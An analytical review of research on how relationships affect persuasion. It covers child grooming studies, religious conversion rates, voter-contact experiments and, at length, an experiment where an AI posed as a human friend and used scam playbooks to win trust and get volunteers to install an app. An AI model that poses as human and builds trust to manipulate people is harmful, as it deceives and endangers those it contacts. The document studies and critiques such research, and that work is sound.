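A widely used 2006 definition, quoted in *Stages of Sexual Grooming* (Winters and Jeglic, 2016), describes grooming as preparing a child, the people around the child and the setting for sexual abuse. The aims are to gain access to the child, make the child comply and keep the abuse secret. A child's compliance is never consent, so "conversion" here means only that the child did what the offender wanted.

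Researchers have not agreed on a definition of online grooming. *The Role of Technology in the Perpetration of Childhood Sexual Abuse* separates grooming, which involves building an intimate relationship with the child, from solicitation, which can be a single request with hardly any contact. The distinction affects any estimate of how long offenders need, because a study that includes only cases with a relationship will find a relationship in all of them.

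### Stage models and trust

The best-known model of online grooming is Rachel O'Connell's, from 2003. *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone in grooming* summarises it as a sequence in which the offender forms a friendship, deepens it, assesses the risk that parents will find out, and then builds trust and dependency in an "exclusivity" stage. The offender introduces sexual topics only after that. In this model, the abuse depends on trust built over several steps.

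Powell, Casey and Rouse (2021), in *Online child sexual offenders' language use in real-time chats*, note that researchers who later used the five-stage model did not always find all five stages, and that some found offenders moving back and forth between them. They also argue that the model is dated, because an offender can now request or send sexual material without building any relationship.

The Sexual Grooming Model, published in 2020, describes in-person abuse. *Sexual Grooming Behaviors* (Winters, 2023) lists its five stages: selecting a victim, gaining access and isolating the child, developing trust, desensitising the child to sexual content and touch, and maintaining the abuse and the secrecy afterwards. The model sets no standard length for grooming, which according to Winters depends on the context, the victim and the offender.

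*The Sexual Grooming Scale* explains how the researchers built the model. They collected 77 behaviours from 51 articles and books, then asked 44 people who had published in that literature to rate how relevant the stages and behaviours were. Eighteen replied, and they judged all five stages relevant. The survey shows that specialists recognise the description, but it cannot show whether an offender who spends longer building trust is more likely to succeed.

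### Measured durations

Powell and colleagues analysed 38 chat logs from two Australian police organisations. Each log had helped to convict the offender. The children were 36 girls and two boys aged 13 to 15, and each offender had approached the child online as a stranger. Contact lasted between one day and 174 days from first message to last. The median was 16 days and the mean was 41, because a minority of long cases raised the average. Each offender and child had between one and 17 separate conversations.

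The researchers sorted the offenders into three groups by their behaviour. The largest group, 20 men, averaged fewer than three conversations and raised sexual matters early, sometimes at first contact. The second group, 13 men, averaged about seven conversations. Only the third group, five men who averaged about 13 conversations and made elaborate plans to meet the child, resembles the patient offender described in the stage models.

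Even 16 days overstates the time that offenders spent building a relationship, because these durations run to the end of the contact, not to the first request. Powell and colleagues mapped the order of events in 15 randomly chosen logs and found that the chats quickly became sexual, even when they began with getting acquainted. Sexual references and requests made up 35% of everything the researchers coded, and talk about the relationship 10%. A further 15% consisted of responses to a child's reluctance or attempts to forestall it, so much of the contact was repeated requests.

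Joleby (2021), in *Technology-assisted child sexual abuse*, also concludes from Swedish court records that offenders did not need prolonged contact. The records covered 122 online cases from 2017 with victims aged 7 to 17. Offenders used pressure, such as threats, bribes and nagging, or "sweet talk", such as compliments and professions of love. Both occurred in cases where the offender and the child were in contact only once.

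By contrast, *Internet-initiated sexual abuse* (2008) reports that most offenders in an older set of cases took time to develop a relationship, including by telephone and with gifts. The cases come from an American survey of police agencies from 2001 and 2002, which covered 129 sexual offences that began with an online encounter. Technology and the law have changed since then. Joleby points out that a major European convention of 2007 defined the crime as proposing a meeting and then taking steps towards it. In countries with such a rule, brief abuse that stays online may never be recorded as grooming, which would make the recorded cases look longer than offending in general.

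The shortest times come from news reports and child-protection bodies. *Paedophiles can successfully groom children online within minutes, experts say* (Johnston, 2016) describes research at Swansea University in which sexual talk began after as little as two minutes. The BBC's *Swansea University anti-grooming project to stop paedophiles* reports that the sample was 200 offenders' chat logs and that in one case a child agreed to meet within 20 minutes. These times are the extremes of a large collection and don't show how long grooming typically takes.

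*Online grooming*, a guide from the international child-protection body WeProtect Global Alliance, gives an average of 45 minutes between the first message and a high-risk grooming conversation in social gaming, citing the risk-intelligence company Crisp, now called Resolver. The fastest took 19 seconds. The 19-second figure also appeared in WeProtect Global Alliance's *Alarming escalation in child sexual abuse online revealed by Global Threat Assessment* (2023), and ISPCAN (2025), a society for the prevention of child abuse, repeats the 45-minute average in its summary of a later report. Both figures measure only the time until the conversation becomes high-risk. The child may not do anything the offender wants until much later, or may leave first.

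| Evidence | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Powell and colleagues, 38 chat logs | First message to last | 1 to 174 days, median 16 |
| Joleby, 122 court cases | All contact between offender and child | A single occasion in some cases |
| BBC, 200 chat logs | Start of chat to agreement to meet | 20 minutes in one case |
| WeProtect Global Alliance, social gaming | First message to high-risk conversation | 19 seconds at the fastest, 45 minutes on average |

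### What can stand in for time

Most child sexual abuse does not start with a stranger's message. In *Online-Initiated Contact and Child Sexual Abuse Severity* (2026), Aslan, Aydogan and colleagues examined 1,511 forensic cases and found that the first contact had been online in 6.0%. A relative, teacher or coach already has access to the child and authority over them, and does not need weeks of conversation to gain either. It is also hard to say how long the grooming took in such cases, because the adult may have known the child for years. Winters and Jeglic cite the view that it may be nearly impossible to identify where grooming begins and ends.

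The child's age matters too. *Understanding cyber grooming in children and adolescents* explains that children may mistake attention for affection and have a limited understanding of sexual boundaries, and that isolated or emotionally neglected children may be at greater risk. An offender can exploit these vulnerabilities from the first conversation.

Offenders can use threats instead of trust. In Joleby's cases, offenders had pressured every child they made perform the most serious acts. Earlier research had treated pressure as an exception, but some of it relied on chats with decoys, adults posing as children. Joleby's results support the view that offenders coerce real children considerably more than decoys, perhaps because a decoy who plays along gives them little reason to threaten. Decoy chats therefore probably make grooming look friendlier than it is.

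Two cases from Swedish radio documentaries, which Joleby retells, show that the length of a case is a poor guide to how much of a relationship was built. In one, a man tricked a 13-year-old girl into a compromising webcam session with a false promise of payment, and she cut off contact. He found her again two years later and, without any relationship having formed, used an image from the session to blackmail her. In the other, a boy of about seven befriended a man through an online game. Over the following two years he gave in to escalating requests, partly because he was lonely and afraid of losing the friendship and partly because the man paid him in game money. Attachment seems to have mattered a great deal in the second case, although its effect can't be separated from that of the payments.

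Some broader evidence suggests that a felt relationship matters. In the online-initiated cases Aslan and colleagues studied, the child most often saw the offender as a friend or boyfriend, and the most serious physical abuse was about twice as common as in the other cases (54.9% against 26.9%). But the victims in these cases were mostly adolescent girls, so the two groups differed in more than how the contact began. A teenager may also come to think of someone as a boyfriend within days, so seeing the offender that way doesn't show that the relationship took long to build.

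### The approaches that failed

None of these studies gives a success rate. BBC's *Online groomers more honest to victims, study finds* reports that offenders contact dozens or even hundreds of children to improve their chances. Most of the children who ignore or block them never appear in a police file. The 38 convictions in the Australian study could have come from 100 approaches, a success rate of 38%, or from 10,000, a rate of 0.38%. Researchers therefore have neither of the rates needed to calculate M, and they cannot run the experiment that would supply them.

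Surveys of children capture some contacts that police never see. According to The Independent's *Millions of children groomed online in global sexual exploitation crisis* (2026), the research institute Childlight combined 147 surveys from 60 countries and estimated that 27% of children experience online grooming. This estimate measures how many children offenders reach, but it does not separate those who broke off contact from those who came to further harm, so it cannot serve as a success rate either.

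The files also omit abuse that succeeded and stayed hidden. Euronews (2026) lists fear, stigma and failure to recognise grooming among the reasons victims do not report it, and notes that cases involving boys are more likely to go unreported. Winters and Jeglic mention speculation that as few as 5% of offenders are ever caught. If careful trust-building helps an offender avoid detection, court files will contain too few of the slow cases. But a long correspondence also gives parents more chances to notice it and leaves the police more evidence. It is unclear which effect is larger, so the true median could be above or below 16 days.

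Good data are scarce. A systematic review of offenders' strategies in real-world interactions, *Unraveling the Complexities of Offender Strategies as Part of Online Sexual Grooming* (2026), included only 12 articles.

### Why grooming looks clearer afterwards

People who know that abuse took place tend to overestimate how visible the warning signs were. *I Knew It All Along* (Winters and Jeglic, 2016) tested this hindsight bias with 526 students, who read a story about a baseball coach and a boy on his team. One group read a version with common grooming behaviours, and another read a version without them. A third group read the grooming version plus a paragraph saying that the coach had been convicted of abusing 20 children. These students had to say what they would have thought if they hadn't known about the conviction.

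Grooming raised the average estimate that the coach was an abuser from 17 to 31 on a scale from 0 to 100, and knowing about the conviction as well raised it to 61. Whether the coach was the boy's uncle made no significant difference.

*Stages of Sexual Grooming*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found even less recognition in advance. They gave 393 students a revised story that left out some of the more conspicuous physical contact. Those who read about every stage up to the abuse put the likelihood at 17 on average, compared with 13 for those who read about none, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many of the students in both experiments attended a college that specialises in criminal justice, so the general public might do worse.

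Training does not remove the bias. In *Hindsight bias in assessing child sexual abuse*, Scurich, Güney and Dietz (2022) had 371 jury-eligible adults rate five interactions between an adult and children. Ratings doubled in hindsight, even among people who had learned to identify possible abuse. A second study randomly assigned 159 people to judge with or without hindsight, and ratings were again twice as high with it. Experience with children does not guarantee that people will recognise grooming either. In *Groomed*, a survey of 865 adults, parents were worse than non-parents at connecting behaviour from the trust-building stage with abuse.

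The stage models of grooming come from cases whose outcome everyone knew. An explicit sexual request in a chat log needs little interpretation, but a friendly chat about hobbies looks like a deliberate stage of trust-building only once the reader knows how it ended. The same problem affects survivors' accounts. *Identification of Red Flag Child Sexual Grooming Behaviors* reports that 99% of adults who had experienced abuse as children recalled at least one of 42 grooming behaviours, and 15 on average. Many of these behaviours, such as giving a child attention, are also part of ordinary childhoods. To judge how distinctive the pattern is, we would need the same figures for adults who were not abused.

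### From children to adults

Research on grooming offers little direct evidence about adults. *Measuring Technology-Facilitated Sexual Violence and Abuse*, a review of questionnaires, found 13 designed to measure online grooming, only two of them specifically for adults. Children's circumstances also differ substantially from those of adults. Children depend on adults, have less experience of manipulation and often cannot get away from the person abusing them. An adult can usually stop replying to a stranger and is better able to check a story.

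The speed of some child cases weakens the argument that a persuader who spends months on an adult victim must have needed months. Offenders in the Australian logs differed widely in how long they spent, although every log led to a conviction. But neither 45 minutes nor 16 days is a good estimate of how long it would take to persuade an adult to send money or join a group, because the people and the requests are too different.

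## Missionaries, religious movements and voter contact: measured conversion rates

Missionaries and election campaigns leave better records of their failures than fraudsters do, because missionaries count the strangers they approach and American states keep public records of who voted. Researchers can therefore count the people who refused as well as those who agreed.

These cases also mix existing relationships, which predate the attempt to persuade (an old friendship, for example), with manufactured ones, which a stranger builds in order to persuade. The multiplier M is about manufactured relationships, but the most striking figures in this field come from existing ones.

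### Personal ties among converts

In 1965 the American sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark described seven conditions that together led people to convert to a small religious group in California, an early branch of the Unification Church. A future convert was under lasting strain, tended to look to religion for answers, was actively seeking such an answer, and met the group at a turning point in life. The person then had or formed a close bond with a member, had few outside ties strong enough to hold them back, and spent much time with the group.

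Lofland and Stark concluded that people tended to join when their ties to members outweighed their ties to everyone else. They based this largely on the histories of people who had converted, and those ties could be a result of growing interest as well as a cause, because someone attracted by a group's beliefs will spend time with its members and make friends there. The phrase "had or formed" also covers existing and manufactured relationships alike.

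### Mormon missions

Stark and another sociologist, William Bainbridge, later obtained the Mormon Church's records of missionary work in Washington State for 1976 and 1977. *Networks and religion ties that bind* (2014) gives the conversion rates they published in 1980.

| How the missionaries met the person | Share who converted |
|---|---|
| Knocking on doors | 0.1% |
| Referral from a Mormon whom the missionaries did not name | 7% |
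| Referral from a Mormon whom they named | 8% |
| Meeting in the home of a Mormon friend or relative | Close to 50% |

*The Basis of Mormon Success* (Stark, 1998) repeats the lowest and highest conversion rates, which are one per 1,000 cold calls and 50% when missionaries meet someone by arrangement in a Mormon friend's or relative's home. The second rate is 500 times the first, but that ratio does not measure the causal effect of the home meeting.

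The main problem is that the two rates have different denominators. The rate for cold calls includes people who had no interest in religion. The rate for home meetings includes only people who had agreed to meet missionaries, so it leaves out anyone who turned down a friend's invitation. Stark notes that friends or relatives have often already made those who agree seriously interested.

Suppose that Mormons raise the subject with 1,000 friends, 20 of them agree to meet missionaries at home and 10 convert. The conversion rate is 50% among the friends who took part in home meetings, but 1% among all the friends approached. The first rate is 500 times the 0.1% rate for cold calls, while the second is 10 times. The numbers of friends are invented, because a real calculation would need to know how many friends members approached. Even the ratio of 10 would partly reflect selection, since members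 choose whom to invite and their friends may resemble them more than strangers do.

When missionaries visited someone a Mormon had referred but did not name that Mormon, the person had no obvious reason to treat them as a friend's guests. Still, 7% of these people converted, 70 times the rate for cold calls. When the missionaries named the friend, the rate was only one percentage point higher. Much of the difference between referrals and cold calls therefore seems to come from which people members chose to refer, or from what those people already thought of Mormons they knew. The missionaries did not assign people to these groups at random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

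More recent records from Brazil are closer to a test of relationships formed in order to persuade. *What Missionary Activities Lead to Baptisms* (Poulsen, 2026) analysed weekly reports from 2011 by 233 missionaries in one southern mission, where Poulsen had served. Each pair of missionaries found about eight new people a week who agreed to a second visit, and baptised 0.22 people a week, or about one for every 37 who agreed. Each additional approach to a stranger was associated with 0.035 more people agreeing to a second visit. Multiplying these figures gives roughly one baptism per 1,000 strangers approached, the same as in Washington. The match may be partly luck, because some of the people who agreed came through referrals.

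Missionaries sometimes brought a local church member to a lesson. Each additional lesson with a member present was associated with 0.0158 more baptisms the following week, 1.8 times the 0.0086 for a lesson without one. Additional referrals from members were not associated with an increase in baptisms over the next four weeks. Poulsen takes this as evidence that forming new social connections mattered more than having existing ones.

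The ratio of 1.8 is much more believable than 500 as the effect of a personal tie, but it may also be inflated. Missionaries may have tried harder to bring a member along when someone already seemed likely to join, and the weekly totals cannot show whether they did. The lack of an effect from referrals is also hard to reconcile with the 7% rate in Washington. At that rate, each extra referral would have been associated with about 0.07 more baptisms, over four times as many as a lesson with a member. A rate from one mission may not apply in another.

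The Brazilian missionaries often found and baptised someone within six weeks, about as long as the campaigns that M is meant to describe. But they also invited people to church and to baptism during that time, so their success reflects repeated requests as well as any relationship.

### Unification Church workshops

The Unification Church recruited strangers through residential workshops, where members worked hard to make guests feel liked. A 1984 Spectator review of a book by the British sociologist Eileen Barker says members never left guests alone and gave them a great deal of attention. In San Francisco they gave Barker a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend".

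For *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), the psychiatrist Marc Galanter tested people at several points in a 21-day sequence of workshops. The table shows his results and Barker's per 100 people who attended the opening two-day workshop.

| Stage | Galanter | Barker |
|---|---|---|
| Attended the two-day workshop | 100 | 100 |
| Continued after it | 29 | Not reported in the review |
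| Joined | 9 | 10, for more than a week |
| Full-time members two years later | Not measured | 4 |

In both studies, about nine in ten people who attended did not join. Most of those who left in Galanter's study did so after the first two days. Counting only the 29 who continued would wrongly raise the conversion rate from 9% to 31%.

According to the data catalogue British Religion in Numbers, Barker's questionnaires from 1978 and 1979 covered 1,621 people who had applied to attend workshops, 217 who had attended and 224 British members. These are separate samples, not successive stages of recruitment, so dividing 217 by 1,621 does not give the share of applicants who attended.

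Galanter found that people who continued after two days felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. The weekend may have persuaded them, or they may have arrived more sympathetic. Those who eventually joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who dropped out later. This fits Lofland and Stark's account, but it also suggests selection, because people usually have or lack such ties before they attend a workshop.

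Neither study has a cold rate. Joining could mean giving up a job and moving in with other members, and hardly anyone would do that after a first conversation. M could therefore be very large for this request, even though most attenders refused. The number of recruits would still be small. If one in 100 strangers approached in the street came to a workshop, and 9% of those joined, the church would gain about one member per 1,100 approaches. The one in 100 is invented, but some people turn down the invitation before every workshop, and the 9% excludes them.

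### Texts from friends and from strangers

Voting experiments can separate persuasion from selection, because researchers can randomly choose who receives a message and then look up who voted. *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout* (Schein, Vafa and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to study texts between friends before the 2018 US midterm elections.

Users sent the texts through Outvote, an app for reminding friends to vote. They picked people from their phone contacts, and the app took them through the list one by one to text each person. It skipped a random 5% of the people, who served as the control group, although users sometimes went back and texted them anyway. Many users also gave up before reaching the end of their list.

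In the main sample of 27,464 people, 43% of those the app did not skip received a text, compared with 17% of those it skipped. Turnout was 2.09 percentage points higher among those not skipped, after adjustment for characteristics such as age and past voting. Only about a quarter of the sample received a text because the app had not skipped them, so the researchers attributed the whole difference to that quarter. For these people, a friend's text raised turnout by 8.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 15.3).

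The interval is wide, and the main sample is only 14% of the 195,118 eligible people. Schein and colleagues kept people whose voting records they could identify reliably and who were high enough on a user's list to have a good chance of receiving a text. Both criteria used information from before the random skipping, so the comparison is still fair. Among people with poorly matched records, the difference in turnout was almost exactly zero, as one would expect if many of those records belonged to somebody else. Still, the result depends on a small part of the data.

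Texts from organisations have much smaller effects. Schein and colleagues cite an average of 0.44 points across earlier experiments. In the largest experiment, during the same midterms, texts sent for the nonprofit Vote.org raised turnout by 0.25 points among about 7.1 million people, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026). In Finland, *Who is Mobilized to Vote by Short Text Messages* (2024) found a larger effect of about 0.9 points among voters aged 18 to 29. VoteAmerica's *2018 November election warm SMS program evaluation* reports an effect of 0.2 points in a 2016 experiment with 1.2 million people who had no earlier contact with the sender.

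A friend's text has about 19 times the effect of the average text from an organisation (8.3 against 0.44 points). Averaged over everyone a campaign hopes to reach, the effect is about five times as large (2.09 against 0.44), because friends often don't send their texts, while automated systems deliver nearly all of theirs.

M compares the shares of people who do what the persuader asks, including those who would have done it anyway, so neither figure is M. In Outvote's experiment, among people for whom the skipping determined whether they got a text, about 67% would have voted without one. A friend's text would raise that to about 75%, and an average text from an organisation would raise it to a little over 67%. The ratio of these two shares is about 1.1. It could not exceed 1.5 even if every friend voted, so turnout is poorly suited to detecting a large multiplier.

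About 98% of the friends' messages were the app's standard text or a slight variation on it, so the sender's identity probably mattered. However, the experiment did not randomly assign people to hear from a friend or a stranger. Friends also chose whom to text, and may have picked people they expected to respond.

*Analysis of Vote Rev mobilization experiment 2018* (Nickerson, 2019) found a smaller effect in Texas. Vote Rev, a campaign group, texted randomly selected people who had voted early and asked them to encourage their friends to vote. Housemates of the people texted were 1.1 percentage points more likely to vote, a result just short of statistical significance. This figure includes housemates who never got the message, so it is more comparable to the 2.09 points than to the 8.3.

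### When the same campaign calls twice

Political scientists have also tested whether a second call from the same campaign adds to the effect of the first. The best-known experiments are four that Melissa Michelson, Lisa García Bedolla and Margaret McConnell published in 2009. *When Does Increasing Mobilization Effort Increase Turnout* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2016) describes two of them in detail and reports a larger new one.

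In New Jersey in 2003, a campaign group tried to reach 2,817 voters aged 18 to 24 by phone or at the door, then randomly assigned about half of them to a reminder call on election day. In Los Angeles County in 2008, the participants were 1,901 Asian American voters who had told a caller that they planned to vote. The campaign randomly assigned 1,501 of them to a follow-up call and the other 400 to no follow-up. Both experiments randomised only the second call, because everyone in both groups was part of the first round of contact.

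| Group | Turnout without a second call | Effect of assigning a second call (pp) | Ratio of turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, everyone | 13.2% | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| New Jersey, reached earlier and said they would vote | 16.9% | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Los Angeles, all of whom had said they would vote | 14% | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| Colorado, reached earlier | 54.1% | 1.2 | 1.02 |

In New Jersey, turnout among people who had said they would not vote or had refused to answer was 3.9 points lower with the call, but this difference was not statistically significant. Saying "yes" to a caller might commit people to voting, much as a small favour commits people to a larger one in the foot-in-the-door method. But the campaign did not randomly assign who said yes, and a reminder may simply be more useful to people who already intend to vote.

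The Colorado experiment covered 139,153 people during the 2014 midterms. Researchers randomly assigned people to an early round of calls and to a late round about three weeks afterwards. Among the 22,120 people whom callers reached in the early round, assignment to a late call raised turnout by 1.2 points. Among all 104,674 people assigned to an early call, including those who never picked up, assignment to a late call had almost no effect (−0.1 points, standard error 0.3).

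Together, these two results imply that the late call lowered turnout by almost half a point among people the early callers had missed. There is no obvious reason for such a drop, so it is probably due to chance, which may also have enlarged the 1.2-point gain.

Some of the early callers also offered to ring again with a reminder. Gerber and colleagues expected this offer to create goodwill, which people might return by voting. The late call raised turnout by 1.0 percentage points among people who had heard the offer and by 1.6 points among those who had not, but neither effect was statistically significant. Even people who had said they wanted the reminder did not clearly respond more. The effect also did not clearly depend on whether people had said they would vote, although the New Jersey results had suggested it would.

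All these ratios compare two requests with one, so they measure the effect of asking again. They are weak evidence about relationships, because two short calls from a campaign do little to build one. A second call also does not always help. In an earlier experiment in Fort Collins, Colorado, calling on both the Sunday and the Monday before an election worked no better than calling on the Monday alone.

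### What existing friendships can tell us about manufactured ones

Even after a month of getting to know someone, a stranger lacks some of an old friend's advantages. The friend has a longer history with the person, often shares other friends, and will still be around after a refusal. Schein and colleagues suggest that friends' texts may work because the appeal is personal, because the recipient knows the sender, or because people do not want to disappoint someone who is counting on them. A manufactured relationship could produce some of these effects, but the stranger also has to keep people talking for weeks.

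A manufactured relationship might have a larger effect than a friend's request, because a practised persuader can do things that a friend sending a stock reminder does not. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that AI was more persuasive than even professional canvassers in text conversations with strangers.

The two kinds of relationship can overlap. Stark and Bainbridge noted that the Mormon Church's official magazine had published detailed instructions for members on making friends with non-Mormons. Stark considers forming attachments to non-members and building their interest in the church to be the approach that really works. A friendship that starts this way is manufactured at first, but after several years it may be as real as any other. The 50% rate for home meetings probably includes both kinds of friendship, as well as relatives, and the published rates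 do not separate them.

Gerber and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their experiment whether the early call made people more responsive or only identified people who answer the phone. They propose giving some people a first call that has nothing to do with voting. Everyone who then received the request to vote would have answered an earlier call, and only the content of that call would differ. To measure M, researchers would also need a randomly chosen group who heard the request with no earlier call. The closest test so far is Freedman and Fraser's telephone experiment, in which an introductory call that asked for nothing made no clear difference.

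## A seven-day experiment with an AI posing as a friend

Gressel and colleagues, who also interviewed scam insiders, ran an experiment in which volunteers texted two strangers for a week. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was an AI. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the volunteers who completed the week, 46% did so when the AI asked and 18% when the human asked.

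The researchers recruited from a university community and its wider networks. After a small pilot, 32 people enrolled and 10 withdrew, leaving 14 women and eight men from 12 countries, most with a degree. The researchers told participants the study was about how people form relationships online. Participants agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, or at least 105 minutes over the week, and communicated only by text message on WhatsApp.

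The human partners worked at the university and had six hours of training in scammers' methods. The AI partner ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Both kinds of partner followed the same general plan but did not share a fixed script. The plan was based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, and it moved from small talk to more personal subjects. Each partner presented as the opposite gender to the volunteer, but the conversations stayed platonic.

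### Trust, messages and suspicion

At the end of the week, volunteers rated both partners from 1 to 5 on several questionnaires. Greenberg's WIRED report, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026), gives average trust scores of 3.78 for the AI and 3.31 for the human. The table shows the difference on each questionnaire. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if people trusted both partners equally.

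| Questionnaire | Example of what it asks | p-value | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Whether one could confide in the partner | 0.004 | 0.70 |
| Connection | Whether the chats made one feel less lonely | 0.020 | 0.54 |
| Reliability | Whether the partner would keep a promise | 0.076 | 0.40 |
| Trust online | Whether one felt comfortable sharing personal details | 0.085 | 0.39 |
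| Overall | Average of the four | 0.007 | 0.64 |

The paper labels its effect sizes r, but the p-values fit a standardised difference, which is the average gap divided by how much the gap varied from person to person. If those gaps followed a bell curve, an overall value of 0.64 would mean about three-quarters of the volunteers trusted the AI more. The AI's lead was clearest on warmth and was not statistically significant on reliability, which seems closer to what an investor would want from an adviser.

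Volunteers also wrote far more to the AI than to the human. Gressel and colleagues report that the AI received 70 to 80% of the volunteers' messages, while Greenberg reports 80%. One volunteer called the AI's company "almost addictive", and several described the AI as a good listener. It also kept trying to draw people into conversation.

This makes the difference in trust harder to interpret. People may have written more to the AI because they liked it, or come to like it because they had exchanged more messages with it. The volunteers were also comparing two partners at once, so anyone who enjoyed one conversation more had a reason to give it most of their free time. The human might have received more attention as the only partner.

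The trust gap may have opened in less than a week. When Kleinert and colleagues tested personal conversations, participants felt closer to a model presented as human than to a human partner after 15 minutes. Gressel and colleagues measured trust in the partners only at the end, so their scores cannot show whether the AI led after the first conversation or gained its lead gradually.

According to Greenberg, only one volunteer concluded that a partner was an AI without being told. Others had moments of doubt, usually because the AI seemed to know so much, but nearly all decided it was human. When the AI forgot someone's name or introduced itself a second time, volunteers accepted an ordinary excuse about being forgetful.

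After the researchers told the volunteers that one of their two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute the result mainly to hindsight bias. That can explain why people feel they should have known, but it does not by itself explain why they chose correctly. The partners must have differed in ways the volunteers had either missed or explained away. Choosing between two partners is also much easier than suspecting one of them unprompted. It is unclear whether those differences would have revealed the AI over a month of contact.

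### Ten people against four

Of only 22 people, about 10 installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. Even among people just like these volunteers, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 27 to 65% for the AI and 7 to 39% for the human (95% confidence intervals).

Because every volunteer received both requests, judging whether the AI really did better requires knowing how many people agreed to only one of them, and the overlap of the two intervals does not show this. If the four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, six people agreed only to the AI's request and nobody agreed only to the human's. A split that uneven would occur about 3% of the time if both requests were equally persuasive. If nobody installed both apps, the split would be ten to four, and one that uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The published percentages are compatible with either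 case. Gressel and colleagues call the difference in compliance significant, but they report p-values only for trust.

The ratio of 2.5 is also fragile. If two fewer people had installed the AI's app and two more had installed the human's, the counts would have been eight and six, a ratio of 1.3.

The percentages also leave out the 10 people who withdrew. Gressel and colleagues describe their reasons as unrelated to the study, but report that people left because of the time commitment or a lack of interest. A persuader loses people for the same reasons while building a relationship.

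| | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Installed the app | About 10 | About 4 |
| Share of the 22 who finished | 46% | 18% |
| Share of all 32 who enrolled | 31% | 12.5% |
| 95% interval for all 32 | 18 to 49% | 5 to 28% |

Counting withdrawals as refusals lowers both rates by almost a third, but the ratio between them stays at 2.5 because anyone who withdrew left both partners at once. For the same reason, the withdrawals cannot show whether the AI or the human was better at keeping people in contact.

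### Nobody received the request on the first day

The experiment compares an AI after a week with a human after a week. The researchers did not ask anyone on the first day, so there is no cold rate and the multiplier M could be almost anything:

| Assumed share who would install the app on day one | M for the AI | M for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
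| 40% | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The cold rate may differ between the two partners. If the AI would have persuaded 31% of the volunteers on the first day and the human 12.5%, the AI would still be 2.5 times as persuasive after a week, even if the week had made neither of them more persuasive.

A high first-day rate is plausible. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, a single short conversation raised signing considerably. Installing a free app takes more effort than signing a petition, but these volunteers had already agreed to cooperate with a study, and their partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team. So some people might have installed almost anything harmless that the team suggested.

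Gressel told Greenberg that building emotional trust "gets them ready to be scammed". That implies M is above 1, which the experiment did not test. The AI scored higher than the human on both trust and compliance, but the two partners differed in many ways. This comparison does not show that the volunteers who trusted a partner most were the ones who installed the app, or that they would have refused a week earlier.

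A randomised comparison of first-day and seventh-day requests would need far more people. It would take about 105 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% on the first day to 31% after a week.

The human partners had a week of daily contact, a plan taken from real scams and people who had promised to keep replying. Their average trust score was slightly above the middle of the scale, but about 18 of the 22 volunteers who finished the week did not install a free app for them. A week of friendly contact therefore does not bring high compliance by itself, at least when the partners are beginners. M could still be high, because there is no cold rate to compare this result with.

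### Different apps and inexperienced humans

Part of the difference between 46% and 18% could come from the apps and the stories that went with them. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI asked volunteers to try a productivity app it claimed to have worked on. Trying a friend's project is a personal favour, and people may feel worse about refusing it than about ignoring a recommendation for a game. Some people also have no interest in puzzles.

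The researchers told Greenberg that they needed different tasks because identical requests from both partners would have made volunteers suspicious. That justifies giving each volunteer two different apps, but not having the AI always recommend the same one. The AI could have recommended the game to half the volunteers and the productivity app to the other half, with the human doing the reverse. Nobody would have received the same request twice, and any difference between the apps would have averaged out.

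Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their human partners lacked the months of practice that real scammers have and the desperation of people working under threat. They describe the human result as a conservative estimate of what a criminal group could achieve. The AI's lead over experienced scammers might therefore be smaller than its lead over university employees. The result also depends on which employees took part, since some people are more enjoyable to text with than others.

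Press reports were less consistent about who the human partners were. Greenberg writes that the researchers described the human partner as an expert in romance scams. Prada (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*, calls the partner a "human scammer". Accounting Today explains that the partners were ordinary people with six hours of training, although its headline calls bots 2.5 times more effective scammers than humans. No one in the experiment lost any money, and neither partner asked for any.

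### Paid contact and a harmless request

Volunteers received a modest payment if they took part on all seven days and completed the final survey. Even so, only 69% of enrolled volunteers finished. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that requiring daily contact prevented them from testing whether an AI can hold people's attention at the start of a scam, when many targets drop out.

The success rate of a real campaign could depend mostly on how many people drop out early. Keeping strangers in touch is the hardest part, and the researchers largely removed it by using paid volunteers, so the 46% install rate doesn't apply to everyone an AI might contact. If, hypothetically, only 5% of strangers stayed in touch for a week and 46% of those installed the app, the rate would be 2.3% of everyone contacted. The install rate among those who stayed could be higher than 46%, though, because people who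 stay without being paid may be more willing than these volunteers were.

They also suggest that their result might be too low, because people from a university are probably more familiar with digital deception than the typical target of a scam, and an AI might do better with more vulnerable people. This is reasonable, but people who volunteer to make friends online for a study are likely to be unusually open to a new acquaintance, which would make the result too high. The experiment cannot show which effect is stronger.

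Installing the app took almost no effort, and anyone who disliked it could delete it a minute later. Gressel and colleagues chose an app because scammers persuade victims to install fraudulent investment platforms, and because they could not ethically take anyone's money. They regard 46% as a measure of practical trust, not a prediction of how many people would lose money. A persuader who gets nearly half of people to install an app may get almost none to send their savings to an investment platform.

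Seven days is also short for a relationship. The researchers stopped there to limit the ethical risks of deceiving people who might become attached, and they acknowledge that they could not observe how trust develops over months. They argue that workers in real scams often need to build only enough trust to hand the target over to a senior colleague. In the experiment, however, the same partner built the trust and made the request.

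### What the developers replied

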